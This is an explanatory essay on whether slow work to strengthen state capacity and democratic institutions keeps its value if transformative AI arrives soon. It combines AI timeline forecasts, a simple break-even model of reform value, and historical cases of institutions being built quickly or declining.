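# Strengthening state capacity and democratic institutions before transformative AI

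## State capacity, democratic institutions and the question AI timelines raise

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through its staff, money, information, legal authority and administration. Democratic institutions are the elections, legislatures, courts, free press and other arrangements that let the public choose, check and remove those in power. Societies usually build both over decades, and much of the work that strengthens them, such as training judges, rewriting civil service rules or changing how a country votes, takes a long time to produce results. But several of the companies developing artificial intelligence expect systems within a few years that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. If they are right, should people who care about good government still work on slow reform? The work might finish too late to matter, or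 it might matter more than before, because governments will have to adapt to the change and steer it with whatever institutions they have by then.

### The parts of state capacity

Scholars often divide state capacity into revenue, coercion, administration and information. Revenue is the ability to raise money. In 1943 the United States began requiring employers to withhold income tax from wages, which made it practical to collect the tax from tens of millions of people. Coercion is the ability to enforce rules, by force if necessary. Haiti's government had lost much of this ability by 2024, when armed gangs controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Administration is the ability to get services to people. India's polio campaigns sent vaccinators door to door to reach well over 100 million children at a time, and the country recorded its last case of wild polio in 2011. Information is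 the ability to know what is happening in the country. Denmark has kept a central register of its residents since 1968 and can count its population without sending anyone a census form.

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same division (extractive, coercive, delivery and informational capacity) to study how the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore respond to competition over AI. Wang adapts an old thesis about war, that outside pressure drives rulers to strengthen the state, and finds that governments invest more in all four capacities the more sharply their leaders perceive a rivalry. All four countries were already building capacity when Wang chose them, so the study cannot show what happens where leaders feel no such pressure. It also concerns the capacity to compete in AI, which may differ a good deal from the capacity to govern it.

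### Capacity, democracy and the rule of law

A state can be capable without being democratic. China opened its first long-distance high-speed railways around 2008 and has since built the world's largest such network, which took money, land, engineers and officials who followed the central government's orders. Its citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of office, and its courts answer to the Party.

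Malawi is close to the reverse case. In February 2020 its judges annulled the previous year's presidential election because of widespread irregularities, including the use of correction fluid on tally sheets, and voters replaced the president in the rerun that June. Few richer democracies have tested their courts and elections so hard. Yet the state struggles to pay for basic services and relies on foreign donors for much of its health spending.

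Denmark has both a capable state and democratic institutions. Its tax authority fills in most people's returns for them, its governments leave office when they lose elections, and in 2021 a special court sentenced a former immigration minister to 60 days in prison for unlawfully separating young asylum-seeking couples. The conviction illustrates the rule of law, which means that public rules bind officials and private parties alike and independent courts apply them. The rule of law can also exist without democracy, at least in some fields. Foreign firms trust Singapore's courts with their commercial disputes, although one party has governed the country since 1959.

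A reform can therefore improve one of these qualities while leaving the others unchanged or damaging them. A good population register that helps a health ministry find unvaccinated children can also help secret police find dissidents. Anyone who wants to strengthen the state before a period of upheaval has to consider power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control that the rest of society can no longer check.

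### Improving institutional decision-making as a cause

Governments, development banks and foundations have long funded institutional reform, but the question about AI arose mostly among donors and researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. They call the work "improving institutional decision-making". In 2017, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem by the researcher Jess Whittlestone. According to Moss, Clayton and Green, who later set up a working group to develop the field, the profile ranked the problem among the most pressing, on the grounds that better decisions in important institutions would help with almost every other problem. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making (especially in important institutions)* lists as promising areas forecasting, the science of decision-making and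 prediction markets (in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens).

The working group grew out of a Facebook group that Ian David Moss started in 2018 and a first official meetup in London in 2019. Its modest plans for 2021 were to have volunteers rank the world's most important institutions, review which interventions work, and draw up a research agenda. Moss and colleagues adopted a standard account of decision quality with six components: framing the decision, setting goals, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly, and committing to act. They defined "key institutions" as centrally managed bodies that directly allocate outsized funds or set rules and norms for many people.

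This cause overlaps only partly with state capacity and democratic reform. Of its six components, only the last, commitment to action, relates to whether a government can carry out its decisions. The working group left open whether legislatures were in scope, because they are not centrally managed. One of its aims was to bring institutions' goals closer to the values of effective altruism, whereas democratic institutions exist to let the public set the goals. Moss and colleagues also conceded that nobody had established whether any intervention in the field reliably makes a difference at scale. That doubt is unrelated to AI and applies however soon or late transformative AI arrives.

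### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff speed

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described an effect well beyond that threshold, ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, or a century of change within a decade, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effects. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and notes that some researchers reject the term or prefer "transformative AI". A system could meet this definition some years before it becomes transformative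 if firms and governments are slow to adopt it.

A timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. The transition is the period in which it arrives and society adjusts. Takeoff speed, which is separate from the timeline, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A government might have ten years to respond to systems it can already see at work if AI arrives early but takes off slowly, or only months if it arrives late but takes off fast. Takeoff speed depends largely on what happens once AI can do AI research. Some researchers expect this automation to speed up progress enough to transform the economy and others doubt it, so METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at predicting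 events) on the question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recently lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff after adding to its model the time developers need to train new systems before a software improvement takes effect.

As of December 2026, estimates of when transformative AI will arrive range from "already" to the middle of the century. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The AI Futures Project extrapolates that an "Automated Coder" will arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.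 Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, according to an October report (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*); earlier in the year he had said three to five. Negele and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts and technical trends for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, find 2030 to 2040 plausible, or possibly earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports median estimates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

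These forecasts concern different things. OpenAI's automated researcher would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), but it would operate inside one company. Elsewhere, OpenAI has said more cautiously that it expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by that date, alongside its own staff. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. An automated AI researcher in 2028 is therefore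 compatible with AGI of this kind in 2050.

The panel's median year for AGI in this sense, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Combining the two gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though medians do not combine exactly. When the institute asked the same experts how much AI will matter by 2040, they gave a 24% chance to an impact comparable to that of agriculture and a further 11% to something greater, on the scale of the rise of humans. That makes a 35% chance of an outcome close to the definition of transformative AI, well above the roughly 20% for AGI by about the same date. So 2050 is not the experts' date for transformative AI.

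Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to 18. These results give some reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though less than it may seem, because most of the misses concerned test scores and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect by now on employment and economic output, which are closer to what "transformative" means.

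### Two positions, and two meanings of "loses value"

Negele and colleagues argue that if roughly human-level AI systems could plausibly emerge within two decades, institutional reform must take that possibility into account. They do not say in which direction it should change reform, and there are two views on this.

On one view, slow institutional work loses value as AI timelines shorten. If transformative AI arrives before a reform starts working, the reform contributes nothing to the transition and may then come into force in a society unlike the one it was designed for. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has raised an objection of this kind.

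On the other view, the same work gains value because institutions shape the transition itself. Governments will decide what AI companies may do and who shares in the gains, and courts and voters may or may not be able to correct them. The transition value of a working institution is what it is worth during that period, measured in years of its ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock's proposal for preparing institutions in advance fits this view. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) comes close to this view from a public administration perspective, arguing that sound governance cannot rest on any one forecast of progress to 2030.

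The disagreement is hard to pin down because "loses value" can mean two things. The first is that a reform is worth less than it would be in a world without transformative AI. Suppose a court reform would bring 30 years of benefit in such a world, but the transition comes early enough to leave only ten of them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the courts' ordinary work after the transition counts for nothing. The reform then loses two thirds of its value, unless its transition value makes up the difference. It breaks even if its transition value equals 20 years of benefit, and above that it is worth more than it would be without transformative AI.

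"Loses value" can also mean that a reform falls behind other uses of the same money and people. Give the court reform a transition value of 30, so that it is now worth 40 where it used to be worth 30. A donor might instead pay for a public laboratory that tests AI models, which would be worth 15 without transformative AI and 60 with it. The court reform has gained value in absolute terms and is no longer the best thing to fund. The opposite can happen too: a reform might drop from 30 to 12 and still be the best option if everything else on the donor's list has dropped to 8. (The figures are invented, and only the order matters.)

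The example compares a general reform, which improves government or democracy across the board, with AI-specific capacity, meaning public bodies, staff, powers and information channels built to understand and govern advanced AI. A grantmaker who can move money freely between the two needs to know which is the better use of it. A justice ministry has to run courts whatever happens, so it may only need to know whether to hurry.

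## The argument that short timelines make slow reform less valuable

The case against starting slow institutional work when transformative AI may be near has five premises:

1. The reform takes longer to work than the time left before transformative AI arrives.
2. A half-finished reform is worth little.
3. What the reform achieves does not outlast the transition.
4. AI could later do the same work more cheaply.
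5. Better uses of the same money and people exist now.

If transformative AI arrives five years into a 20-year programme to train judges and clear court backlogs, the programme will be unfinished. If the finished parts do little and nothing survives the transition, the programme will have lost nearly all the value it would have had without AI. Cheap AI labour is another reason to delay such reform, even if the improved courts would last. A justice ministry that can soon use AI to sort case files may do better to wait than to spend two decades hiring clerks.

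The premise about better uses does not depend on the other four and could hold even if the courts programme finished in time. On its own, though, it shows only that slow reform is now less valuable than other work.

A fast takeoff gives governments less time to finish a reform. It also shortens the period in which AI is good enough to help run a ministry but has not yet forced the ministry to make its hardest decisions. Expecting AI to rebuild government cheaply and in time therefore means expecting a fairly slow takeoff.

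### Who makes the argument

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield, each of whom wants to be ahead although one careless step could kill them all. A reader asked whether new institutions, such as prediction markets, better voting systems and charter cities (new cities with their own laws), might make society more competent to deal with this. The reader admitted that such ideas could take decades to mature and that AI might come sooner, but thought them worth pursuing in case AI arrives after 2050. Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal but not his focus, partly because the "timelines don't match up" problem was big. (He also thought the long-run effects of reforms very hard to predict.)

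The reply doesn't estimate how long any reform would take or when transformative AI will arrive, so its premise about timing is unsupported. Karnofsky still saw a role for institutional work. He wanted to find out which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help governments judge and adopt those measures, though some of these changes might also be slow.

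Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, came to a similar view around 2021 in its *Medium Investigation* of democratic and institutional reform. The charity argued that the case for reform weakens if existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) is urgent, because donors would then probably do more good by reducing the risk directly. Its researchers spent about 15 days on the whole investigation and did not model this comparison in detail.

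They also advised donors to study reforms before promoting them, since a slightly better reform later beats a slightly worse one now if the future is long. In their investment analogy, money that earns 4.5% a year from year ten overtakes the same sum earning 4% from today, but only after 92 years. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade cannot wait that long, and the years of study further delay any reform.

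*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI takes over all AI research by 2035 or 2045 than if it does so by 2027. This is because politicians need years to climb from junior posts to influential ones. In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to concentrate on AGI because it judged this the best use of its own staff. It acknowledged that the bet might not pay off.

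In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of whether the movement should do more to protect the rule of law and checks and balances, one commenter objected that some systemic changes might come too late to be useful. Another participant replied that this is true of most things effective altruists fund, apart from direct services such as handing out malaria nets. Research and advocacy also take years and depend on other people's decisions, so delay alone is no reason to prefer a narrow project to a systemic one.

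That answer is correct but incomplete. A two-year project and a 20-year reform are both slow compared with distributing malaria nets, but a short timeline reduces the value of the reform much more.

### A simple model

The value of a reform can be split into two parts:

**value = ordinary benefits until AI arrives + (share of the reform in place at arrival × transition value)**

Suppose that a reform yields one unit of benefit a year at full strength and that its benefits build up at a steady rate until then. Without transformative AI, they would continue until year 50. If AI arrives earlier, nothing after its arrival counts except the transition value. (These figures are invented for illustration and do not come from any published estimate.)

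Without AI, a 20-year reform is worth 40 units, with 10 from the 20 years of build-up and 30 from the 30 years at full strength. If AI arrives in year five, the reform is a quarter built and has yielded only 0.625 units. To be worth 40 again, it must get the remaining 39.375 from a quarter of its full transition value, so that full value must be 157.5. The courts in the earlier example, if fully reformed, would have to do as much good during the transition as in about 150 years of ordinary work.

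A two-year project is worth 49 units without AI and 4 if AI arrives in year five. The project is complete by then, so it gets its full transition value, and a transition value of 45 units would make up the difference.

More generally, if a reform takes *L* years and AI arrives in year *T*, before the reform is complete, its ordinary benefits come to *T*²/2*L* and its share in place is *T*/*L*. An earlier arrival therefore reduces both the ordinary benefits of an unfinished reform and the share of it in place for the transition. Once the reform is complete, the break-even transition value equals the number of ordinary years lost, regardless of lead time. The 20-year reform needs a transition value of 75 to break even if AI arrives in year ten and 30 if it arrives in year 20, when the two-year project also needs 30.

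*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, written in 2022 by an OpenAI employee working on AI policy, argues that the right actions are mostly the same on any reasonable timeline and differ only at extremes, such as one year against 100. Two of its examples, getting competent people into government and starting serious AI regulation, are worth doing soon on almost any forecast. But the claim fits general reform with a long lead time less well, because the break-even point for such reform drops by four fifths between year five and year 20, neither of which is extreme.

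The break-even point does not determine which project a donor should fund. If the 20-year reform and the two-year project cost the same and AI arrives in year five, the reform is the better choice only if its transition value is more than 13.5 plus four times the project's. For example, if the project's transition value is 20, the reform's must exceed 93.5.

Three of the model's assumptions make a large difference:

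- **Nothing lasts.** The model builds in the premise that the reform's effects do not outlast the transition. If work on the reform simply continued through the transition and its benefits kept arriving until year 50, it would lose nothing, and any transition value at all would be a gain.
- **The reform would never happen otherwise.** *Could I have some more systemic change please sir* takes a different approach and counts only the years by which a campaign brings a reform forward, with ten as its guess. On that basis a campaign for the 20-year reform is worth 10 units without AI, not 40. It also has less to lose, and its break-even point with AI in year five drops from 157.5 to 37.5.
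- **The reform succeeds.** Founders Pledge was 90% confident that fewer than half of attempts at reform succeed, and thought it as likely as not that the rate is 20% or lower. A low success rate shrinks the reform's value with and without AI in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays where it is. But it counts heavily against reform when a donor compares it with a surer project.

### Thresholds, early gains and uncertain dates

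Many reforms do not build up value steadily, and some are worth nothing until complete. A 20-year reform of this kind yields 30 units without AI and none if AI arrives in year five. In that case it also contributes nothing to the transition, so its value is zero however much the transition matters.

Other reforms do much of their good early. If the first five years of work bring half the full benefit and the next 15 bring the rest, the reform is worth 42.5 units without AI. It breaks even at 82.5, just over half the break-even figure for a reform whose benefits build up steadily.

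The argument so far assumes a known arrival date, which no forecaster claims to have. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. The book would come too late in about one case out of five, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

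The book is a threshold project with a short lead time. Given a median arrival date of 2038, a 20-year threshold reform begun now has less than an even chance of finishing before AI arrives. The last column of the table uses a rough version of Ord's forecast: a 20% chance that AI arrives in year five, 30% in year ten, 30% in year 25, and a 20% chance that it does not arrive within 50 years.

| Reform | Worth without AI | Ordinary benefit by year 5 | Share in place in year 5 | Break-even transition value, AI in year 5 | Break-even transition value, uncertain date |
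|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year project, steady build-up | 49 | 4 | All | 45 | 35.6 |
| 20-year reform, steady build-up | 40 | 0.625 | A quarter | 157.5 | 53.3 |
| 20-year reform, early gains | 42.5 | 1.25 | Half | 82.5 | 45.4 |
| 20-year reform, threshold | 30 | 0 | None | Cannot break even | 75 |

When the arrival date is uncertain, even the threshold reform can break even, because it finishes in time if AI arrives in year 25. The slow reforms gain the most from allowing for uncertain dates, although the two-year project still needs the least to break even. Most of the improvement comes from the later dates, and little from the uncertainty itself. If AI were certain to arrive in year 12, near Ord's median, the 20-year reform with steady build-up would break even at about 61, close to the 53 it needs when the date is uncertain.

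The arrival date may also be a poor guide to when institutions matter most. *Timelines to what* (2026) reports that Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be automated by March 2031, but spreads what he calls "decision importance" over a longer period: about 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. If these shares reflect when people will make the important decisions, a 20-year reform begun in January 2027 would on average be at least a third complete at the time of those decisions.

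In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that a European AI project would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important thing to build if it were ten. Because the date is uncertain, he rejects the advice to back only projects that produce results within a year or two, and would rather have different people specialise in preparing for different dates. For a donor who shares his forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives soon is therefore a reason to put less money into slow reform, but not to stop funding it.

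### What a half-finished reform is worth

Whether unfinished reforms do any good depends largely on how they take effect. Some legal changes do nothing until the last step. Since 2007, American states have been joining an agreement to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The agreement takes effect only when its members hold 270 electoral votes. They now hold more than 200, and the agreement has not yet affected an election. In Nevada, a ranked choice voting amendment needed voters' approval at two general elections in a row. Voters approved it in 2022 but rejected it in 2024, so the old rules stayed in force throughout.

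Administrative reforms more often work piece by piece. When the United States began to hire federal officials by examination in 1883, the new law covered only about a tenth of posts, but applicants for those posts had to pass one long before the system reached the rest of the government. Training judges works the same way, because each judge can hear cases as soon as the training ends. The premise is false for reforms like these, at least for ordinary benefits.

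Reformers can also introduce a new voting system one city at a time, without waiting for the rest of the country. In 2018 Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. According to *The Most Neglected Intervention in Effective Altruism*, an advocate's case for electoral reform, winners under the new system had much broader support than before, and more than 70% of voters surveyed found it easy to use. The survey came from the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, and by the essay's own account, large peer-reviewed studies are still scarce. North Dakota's legislature banned the system in 2025, but by then Fargo had used it in several elections.

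Fargo also shows a weakness in the model, which uses one share for both ordinary benefits and transition value. Approval voting can improve Fargo's choice of city commissioners, but commissioners have almost no say over how the United States regulates AI. A national campaign that persuaded a quarter of American cities to adopt approval voting might bring a quarter of the ordinary benefit and almost none of the transition value. Similarly, better training for a quarter of a country's judges may improve a quarter of its ordinary cases, but a dispute over a president's emergency powers will probably end up before a single supreme court.

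A reform can also be formally complete but lack the power to do its job. Gregory and Maheshwari, who write about institutions meant to protect the long-term future, imagine a council for future generations that exists for 50 years but whose recommendations are not binding. Founders Pledge lists six countries that have had official bodies for future generations, and those in Finland, Scotland and Singapore are limited to research, advice and education. Hungary's could take legal action and lasted four years, and Israel's could veto legislation and lasted five. Two cases are too few to show that these bodies were short-lived because of their power.

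An unfinished reform can do harm. In 2003 the US government moved FEMA, its disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security along with 21 other bodies. FEMA was still adjusting to the reorganisation when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and its response was notoriously poor. Officials and scholars disagree about how much of the failure to blame on the move, but an agency in the middle of a merger is probably less prepared for a disaster. Reform campaigns carry a smaller risk of this kind. The Center for Election Science has warned that if ranked choice voting fails or a state repeals it, voters may turn against every alternative to the existing system. In the model, the share in place at arrival would be negative in cases like these.

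However, some advocates claim that a campaign does good before it changes any law. *The Most Neglected Intervention in Effective Altruism* proposed electoral reform as a cause that could unite frustrated voters before the 2026 midterm elections, and suggested recruiting at least 50 congressional candidates to run on it. The essay called the idea unproven at scale and supported it mainly with surveys showing that many Americans want more political choices. Those surveys measure discontent with the two main parties, but they don't show that a campaign for a new voting system would change who wins.

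Partial success is more plausible when a measure works one organisation at a time. Karnofsky told Wiblin that partial victories matter, and that safety measures can help even if only some AI companies adopt them. Government inspection of AI companies could work similarly, since inspectors who covered only the three largest developers might still see most of the systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

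Reformers can sometimes choose which parts of a reform to finish first. A government that plans to retrain its whole civil service over 20 years could begin with the few hundred officials who would handle an AI emergency. Suppose the first five years delivered everything the transition required but only a quarter of the ordinary benefit. If AI arrived in year five, the 20-year reform would break even at about 39 instead of 157.5, slightly below the figure for the two-year project. The part that mattered for the transition would take only five years, though, and the remaining 15 would be ordinary civil service reform.

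## How long institutions take to build and how fast they can be lost

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, which dealt with countries that suffer repeated violence, calculated that a fragile state would need roughly twenty years to build an adequate bureaucracy if it kept pace with the fastest reformers. That is about the same lead time as the slow reforms above. The report's standard was "good enough governance", meaning no more than adequate.

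| Measure | Years at the average pace of the 20 fastest countries | Years at the pace of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military in politics | 17 | 10 |
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption (country-risk ratings) | 27 | 14 |
| Control of corruption (governance indicators) | 27 | 16 |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

The World Bank's estimates of how long fragile states would take to build institutions are projections. For bureaucratic quality, which experts rate from 0 to 4, the average fragile state scored 1 and the threshold was 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi. Dividing this 1.5-point gap by the average yearly gain of the 20 fastest improvers between 1985 and 2009 gives 20 years. Guyana, the fastest, gained 0.125 points a year, which gives 12 years. The World Bank describes the results as the time these countries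 took, but its 41-year figure for the rule of law can't have been observed, because the data cover only 24 years and the rule-of-law ratings go back only to 1996.

The projections are also optimistic, since most countries moved more slowly than the fastest 20. The World Bank concluded that no country was likely to complete the change in three to five years, the usual horizon of political leaders and donors. Even South Korea, with money, political will and a well-educated population, took a generation. Rebuilding a weak state's whole administration or its courts would therefore take longer than the time left on any short timeline, and establishing the rule of law would probably take too long on most medium ones.

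### Copying the form of an institution

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) made a similar calculation over a longer period in *Capability Traps?*. They took four ratings of how well governments carry out their policies and rescaled each so that the worst country, usually Somalia, scored about 1 and the best, usually Singapore, about 10. They then assumed that every country started at Somalia's level at independence, calculated its average yearly progress since, and used that rate to project how long it would take to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest states, the average ranged from 325 years on one rating to 1,204 on another. Haiti would need between about 600 and 4,000 years, and India, which was well above the median, between 29 and 116.

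Pritchett and colleagues describe this arithmetic as illustrative, not as a prediction, and the results depend heavily on the date of independence. The Republic of the Congo scored slightly below Haiti for government effectiveness, but its projection is 158 years and Haiti's is 640, because the Congo became independent in 1960 and Haiti in 1804. Singapore reached the top of the scale within 43 years of independence.

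A later paper by the same three researchers, *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock 2016), relies less on that assumption. It tracked ratings of 102 developing countries from 1996 to about 2012. Only eight had strong capability by the end, and 36 of the 49 weakest were getting worse. A country that improved faster than 90% of the others would still need 78 years to move from the top of the "weak" category to the bottom of the "strong" one.

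Capable institutions take a long time to build partly because a government can copy their form without their function. Donors and ministers can easily check whether a country has passed a civil service law, opened an anti-corruption office or bought accounting software, but it is much harder to check what thousands of teachers, clerks and police officers do each day. An organisation can therefore win money and approval by looking like a successful one, and its staff have little reason to risk changing how they work. Pritchett and colleagues borrow the term "isomorphic mimicry" for this.

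Their clearest example is a school programme that India launched in 2001, which paid for more teachers and training and better buildings. A 1996 survey had found 48% of teachers absent in the rural areas of several states, and when researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure was the same. *Folk and the Formula* (Pritchett, 2013) describes a similar result from an experiment in Rajasthan that gave government nurses new time clocks, outside monitors and bonuses for turning up. After 18 months, only a third of these nurses were at their clinics on the required days, the same share as among nurses outside the scheme. Official records showed the nurses in the scheme absent about 5% of the time.

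A reform can take years to work after it becomes law, and it may never work. This risk is lower for something like a vaccine, which works much the same way everywhere. It is higher for courts, schools and inspectorates, because they depend on the judgement of many people whom nobody can watch closely.

Pritchett and colleagues also warn against asking a new institution to do too much too soon. In Kenya and Pakistan, according to the World Bank, customs officers collected more as the official tariff rose, up to a rate of about 60%. Above that rate, they collected no more, because importers had more to gain from bribing them. An institution that copes in ordinary years may fail in the same way when the stakes suddenly rise, as they would during the transition to transformative AI.

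### How much of this applies to rich democracies

We can learn little from the number of years in these projections about countries such as France or the United States, which passed the thresholds long ago. On the ten-point scale that Andrews and colleagues used, "strong" capability begins at 6.5, and a typical developed country scores about 8. Some of the ratings also could not register further progress, because Singapore and Israel already have the maximum for bureaucratic quality.

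Rich countries should be quicker at creating new bodies, because they already have trained staff, tax revenue and working courts. The World Bank gives this as one reason why most of Europe and Japan rebuilt their institutions fast after the Second World War. Another is that they had fought foreign enemies rather than civil wars. But rich democracies also face obstacles such as lawsuits, second chambers and well-organised interest groups, and none of these calculations measures how much time those add.

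The gap between form and function does carry over to rich countries, and so does the variation within a single state. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, and its Election Commission runs the largest elections in the world, yet many of the country's teachers don't show up for work. Andrews and colleagues argue from such contrasts that one organisation can improve while the state around it does not. If that holds in poor countries, it should hold at least as well in rich ones, and improving a single agency is then a more realistic aim than improving a whole civil service when time is short.

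### Institutions built after a shock

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's plans for AI policy, Watney points out that the United States created NASA and DARPA and passed the National Defense Education Act within a year of the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Congress also created the Department of Homeland Security in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. These changes happened much faster than any in the World Bank's table.

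NASA opened on 1 October 1958, just under 12 months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It started with about 8,000 employees and several laboratories because it took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915. In 1960 it also acquired the army's best rocket engineers. NASA sent its first astronaut into space in 1961 and landed two on the Moon in 1969, but it was building on an organization that was already 43 years old when NASA opened.

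DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, took four months to set up. It could start quickly because it was a small office that paid universities and companies to do the research. It soon lost most of its space projects to NASA and had to find other work. Its best-known success, the computer network that grew into the internet, first operated in 1969.

The National Defense Education Act became law 11 months after Sputnik. Members of Congress had been preparing student-aid bills before the launch, and the act created no large new organisation. It sent roughly a billion dollars through existing schools and universities for loans, fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. College enrolment grew quickly in the following decade, though the baby boom makes it hard to tell how much the act contributed. Anyone who began a doctorate on one of its first fellowships in 1959 would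 probably not have finished before 1962 or 1963.

The Department of Homeland Security has a poorer record. Congress passed the law creating it 14 months after the September 11 attacks, and most of the 22 existing bodies moved into the department about three months later, bringing some 180,000 staff. FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina followed in 2005, and two decades after the department opened, the government's auditors still listed parts of its management as high-risk. One of the bodies the department absorbed, the Transportation Security Administration, had been built almost from scratch and hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in its first year. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

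Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is a more encouraging case. The government announced it in April 2020, staffed it with civil servants and people from the drug industry, and put a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, in charge. It reserved doses of seven vaccine candidates, and on 8 December, less than eight months after the announcement, Britain became the first country to give the public a fully tested Covid vaccine. Companies and universities invented the vaccines, an established regulator approved them, and the National Health Service injected them, so the taskforce did not have to. In 2022 the government closed the taskforce and divided its work among other bodies.

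So a rich state can create a useful institution in four to 12 months, and the premise about timing is false for a single well-defined body. The successes had two advantages that general reform usually lacks. A shock had removed much of the political resistance, and each new body could draw on people and organisations that had taken decades to build. The screeners are the weakest of these cases because the government mostly had to recruit and train them from scratch. It is also easy to overestimate how often shocks produce new agencies, because people forget the shocks that produced none.

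### How fast institutions decline

The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' institutions, and combines the answers into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, put the United States at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone the score fell by 24%, the largest one-year drop in US data going back to 1789. A decline of that size took Viktor Orbán in Hungary more than four years, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about a decade each.

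The index's score for how well Congress checks the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 election score still reflects the 2024 vote. These scores depend on expert opinion, and experts who dislike a government may rate it too harshly. However, *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) finds that other measures fell as well, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size.

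Democratic gains are usually slower than losses. V-Dem counts eight countries that are becoming more democratic without a recent decline. The Gambia's score has risen the most in that group, by 0.41 in nine years, or less than 0.05 a year, while the United States' score fell by 0.18 in one year.

Countries recovering from a recent decline can improve much faster than that. Mauritius's government had censored the media and wiretapped journalists before voters replaced it in 2024, and the country has regained 0.29 in two years. Poland has regained 0.23 in three years but is still below its level in 2015, when its decline began. Zambia restored democracy in 2022 but had lost it again by 2025. Nord and colleagues count ten recoveries now under way. In five of them, the country reversed its decline before its democracy broke down.

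Administrative capacity can disappear just as quickly. The US federal government lost more than 250,000 jobs in 2025, about 9% of its civilian workforce, mostly through resignations and early retirement. The Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, had grown from around 80,000 staff to 102,000 in a little over two years, after Congress increased its funding in 2022. By May 2025 it was down to about 76,000. The US Agency for International Development, founded in 1961, stopped operating as a separate agency on 1 July 2025, less than six months after the new administration froze foreign aid.

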